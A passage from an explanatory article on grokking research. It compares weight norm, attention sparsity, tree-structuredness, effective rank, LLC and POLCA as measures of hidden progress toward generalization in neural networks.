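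The models soon did well on new sentences like those in training, but took much longer to handle sentences that distinguish the rules. When researchers would normally have stopped training, average accuracy on these sentences was below 40% for questions and below 50% for a similar task with verb tenses. With more training, it reached roughly 80%. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking, although the delay is between two kinds of generalization rather than between memorization and generalization.

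Models of medium depth generalized most often, while very shallow and very deep ones usually failed. Murty and colleagues asked which of three measures could identify the best depth:

- weight norm, the overall size of the weights, adjusted for the number of layers;
- attention sparsity, or how strongly heads concentrate on a few tokens;
- tree-structuredness, or how well a computation that combines words into nested phrases can approximate the model's internal processing.

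Weight size and attention sparsity rose in every model. The shallow models ended up with the largest weights and the sparsest attention but never generalized. Only tree-structuredness was highest at the depth that worked best. In modular addition, the sum of squared weights instead fell as the network generalized, so neither a rise nor a fall in weight size reliably indicates generalization.

Murty and colleagues say that tree-structuredness can predict structural grokking. They show that it ranks the best of three model depths first on each of two tasks, but not that it predicts when a particular model will generalize. The score also rose in the models that failed, so a rise would have produced false alarms, and they describe its emergence as coinciding with generalization. Tree-structuredness worked best of the three measures, but it is also the least general and uses the most knowledge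 of the task, since it assumes that the ability depends on nested phrases.

### What researchers give up for generality

The measures that are easiest to apply to large language models are the least informative. Effective rank works on a 12-billion-parameter model, but neither it nor the routing-pathway measures for OLMoE identify an ability. POLCA and crosscoders require much more analysis, but they produce groups or features that people can name. In the LLC study, the names of the stages came from separate tests of word pairs, phrases and induction heads.

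The causal condition for a progress measure is also hard to meet without a known mechanism. Researchers can suppress an induction head and see whether copying gets worse. But lowering the effective rank or the LLC would change many parts of the model at once, so if the model then lost an ability, researchers would learn little about the cause.

The weight-decay experiments by Lin and Wang are a partial exception, because they alter training itself without needing a circuit. The orderly response they found in the parity task also appeared before generalization in modular addition and in a sparse parity task. But establishing this took 239,260 additional training branches across 70 runs, and the response shows only that regularization has begun to control the timing.

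General measures look more useful for deciding where to search for circuits. If the LLC of one head changes sharply between two checkpoints, or POLCA isolates a group of similar examples, researchers can look for a circuit there and test it by ablation. The measure has to be informative for this purpose, but it doesn't have to give advance warning.

A sensible next step would be to apply these measures to the modular addition network, where the timing of memorization, circuit formation and cleanup is known. None of the LLC, geometry and POLCA studies described here included that network. A measure that changed near epoch 1,400, when the circuit began to form, would be worth testing as an early warning in pretraining. One that changed only near epoch 9,400 would have failed to detect the hidden progress, and one that changed equally in networks that never generalize would be responding to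 something else.
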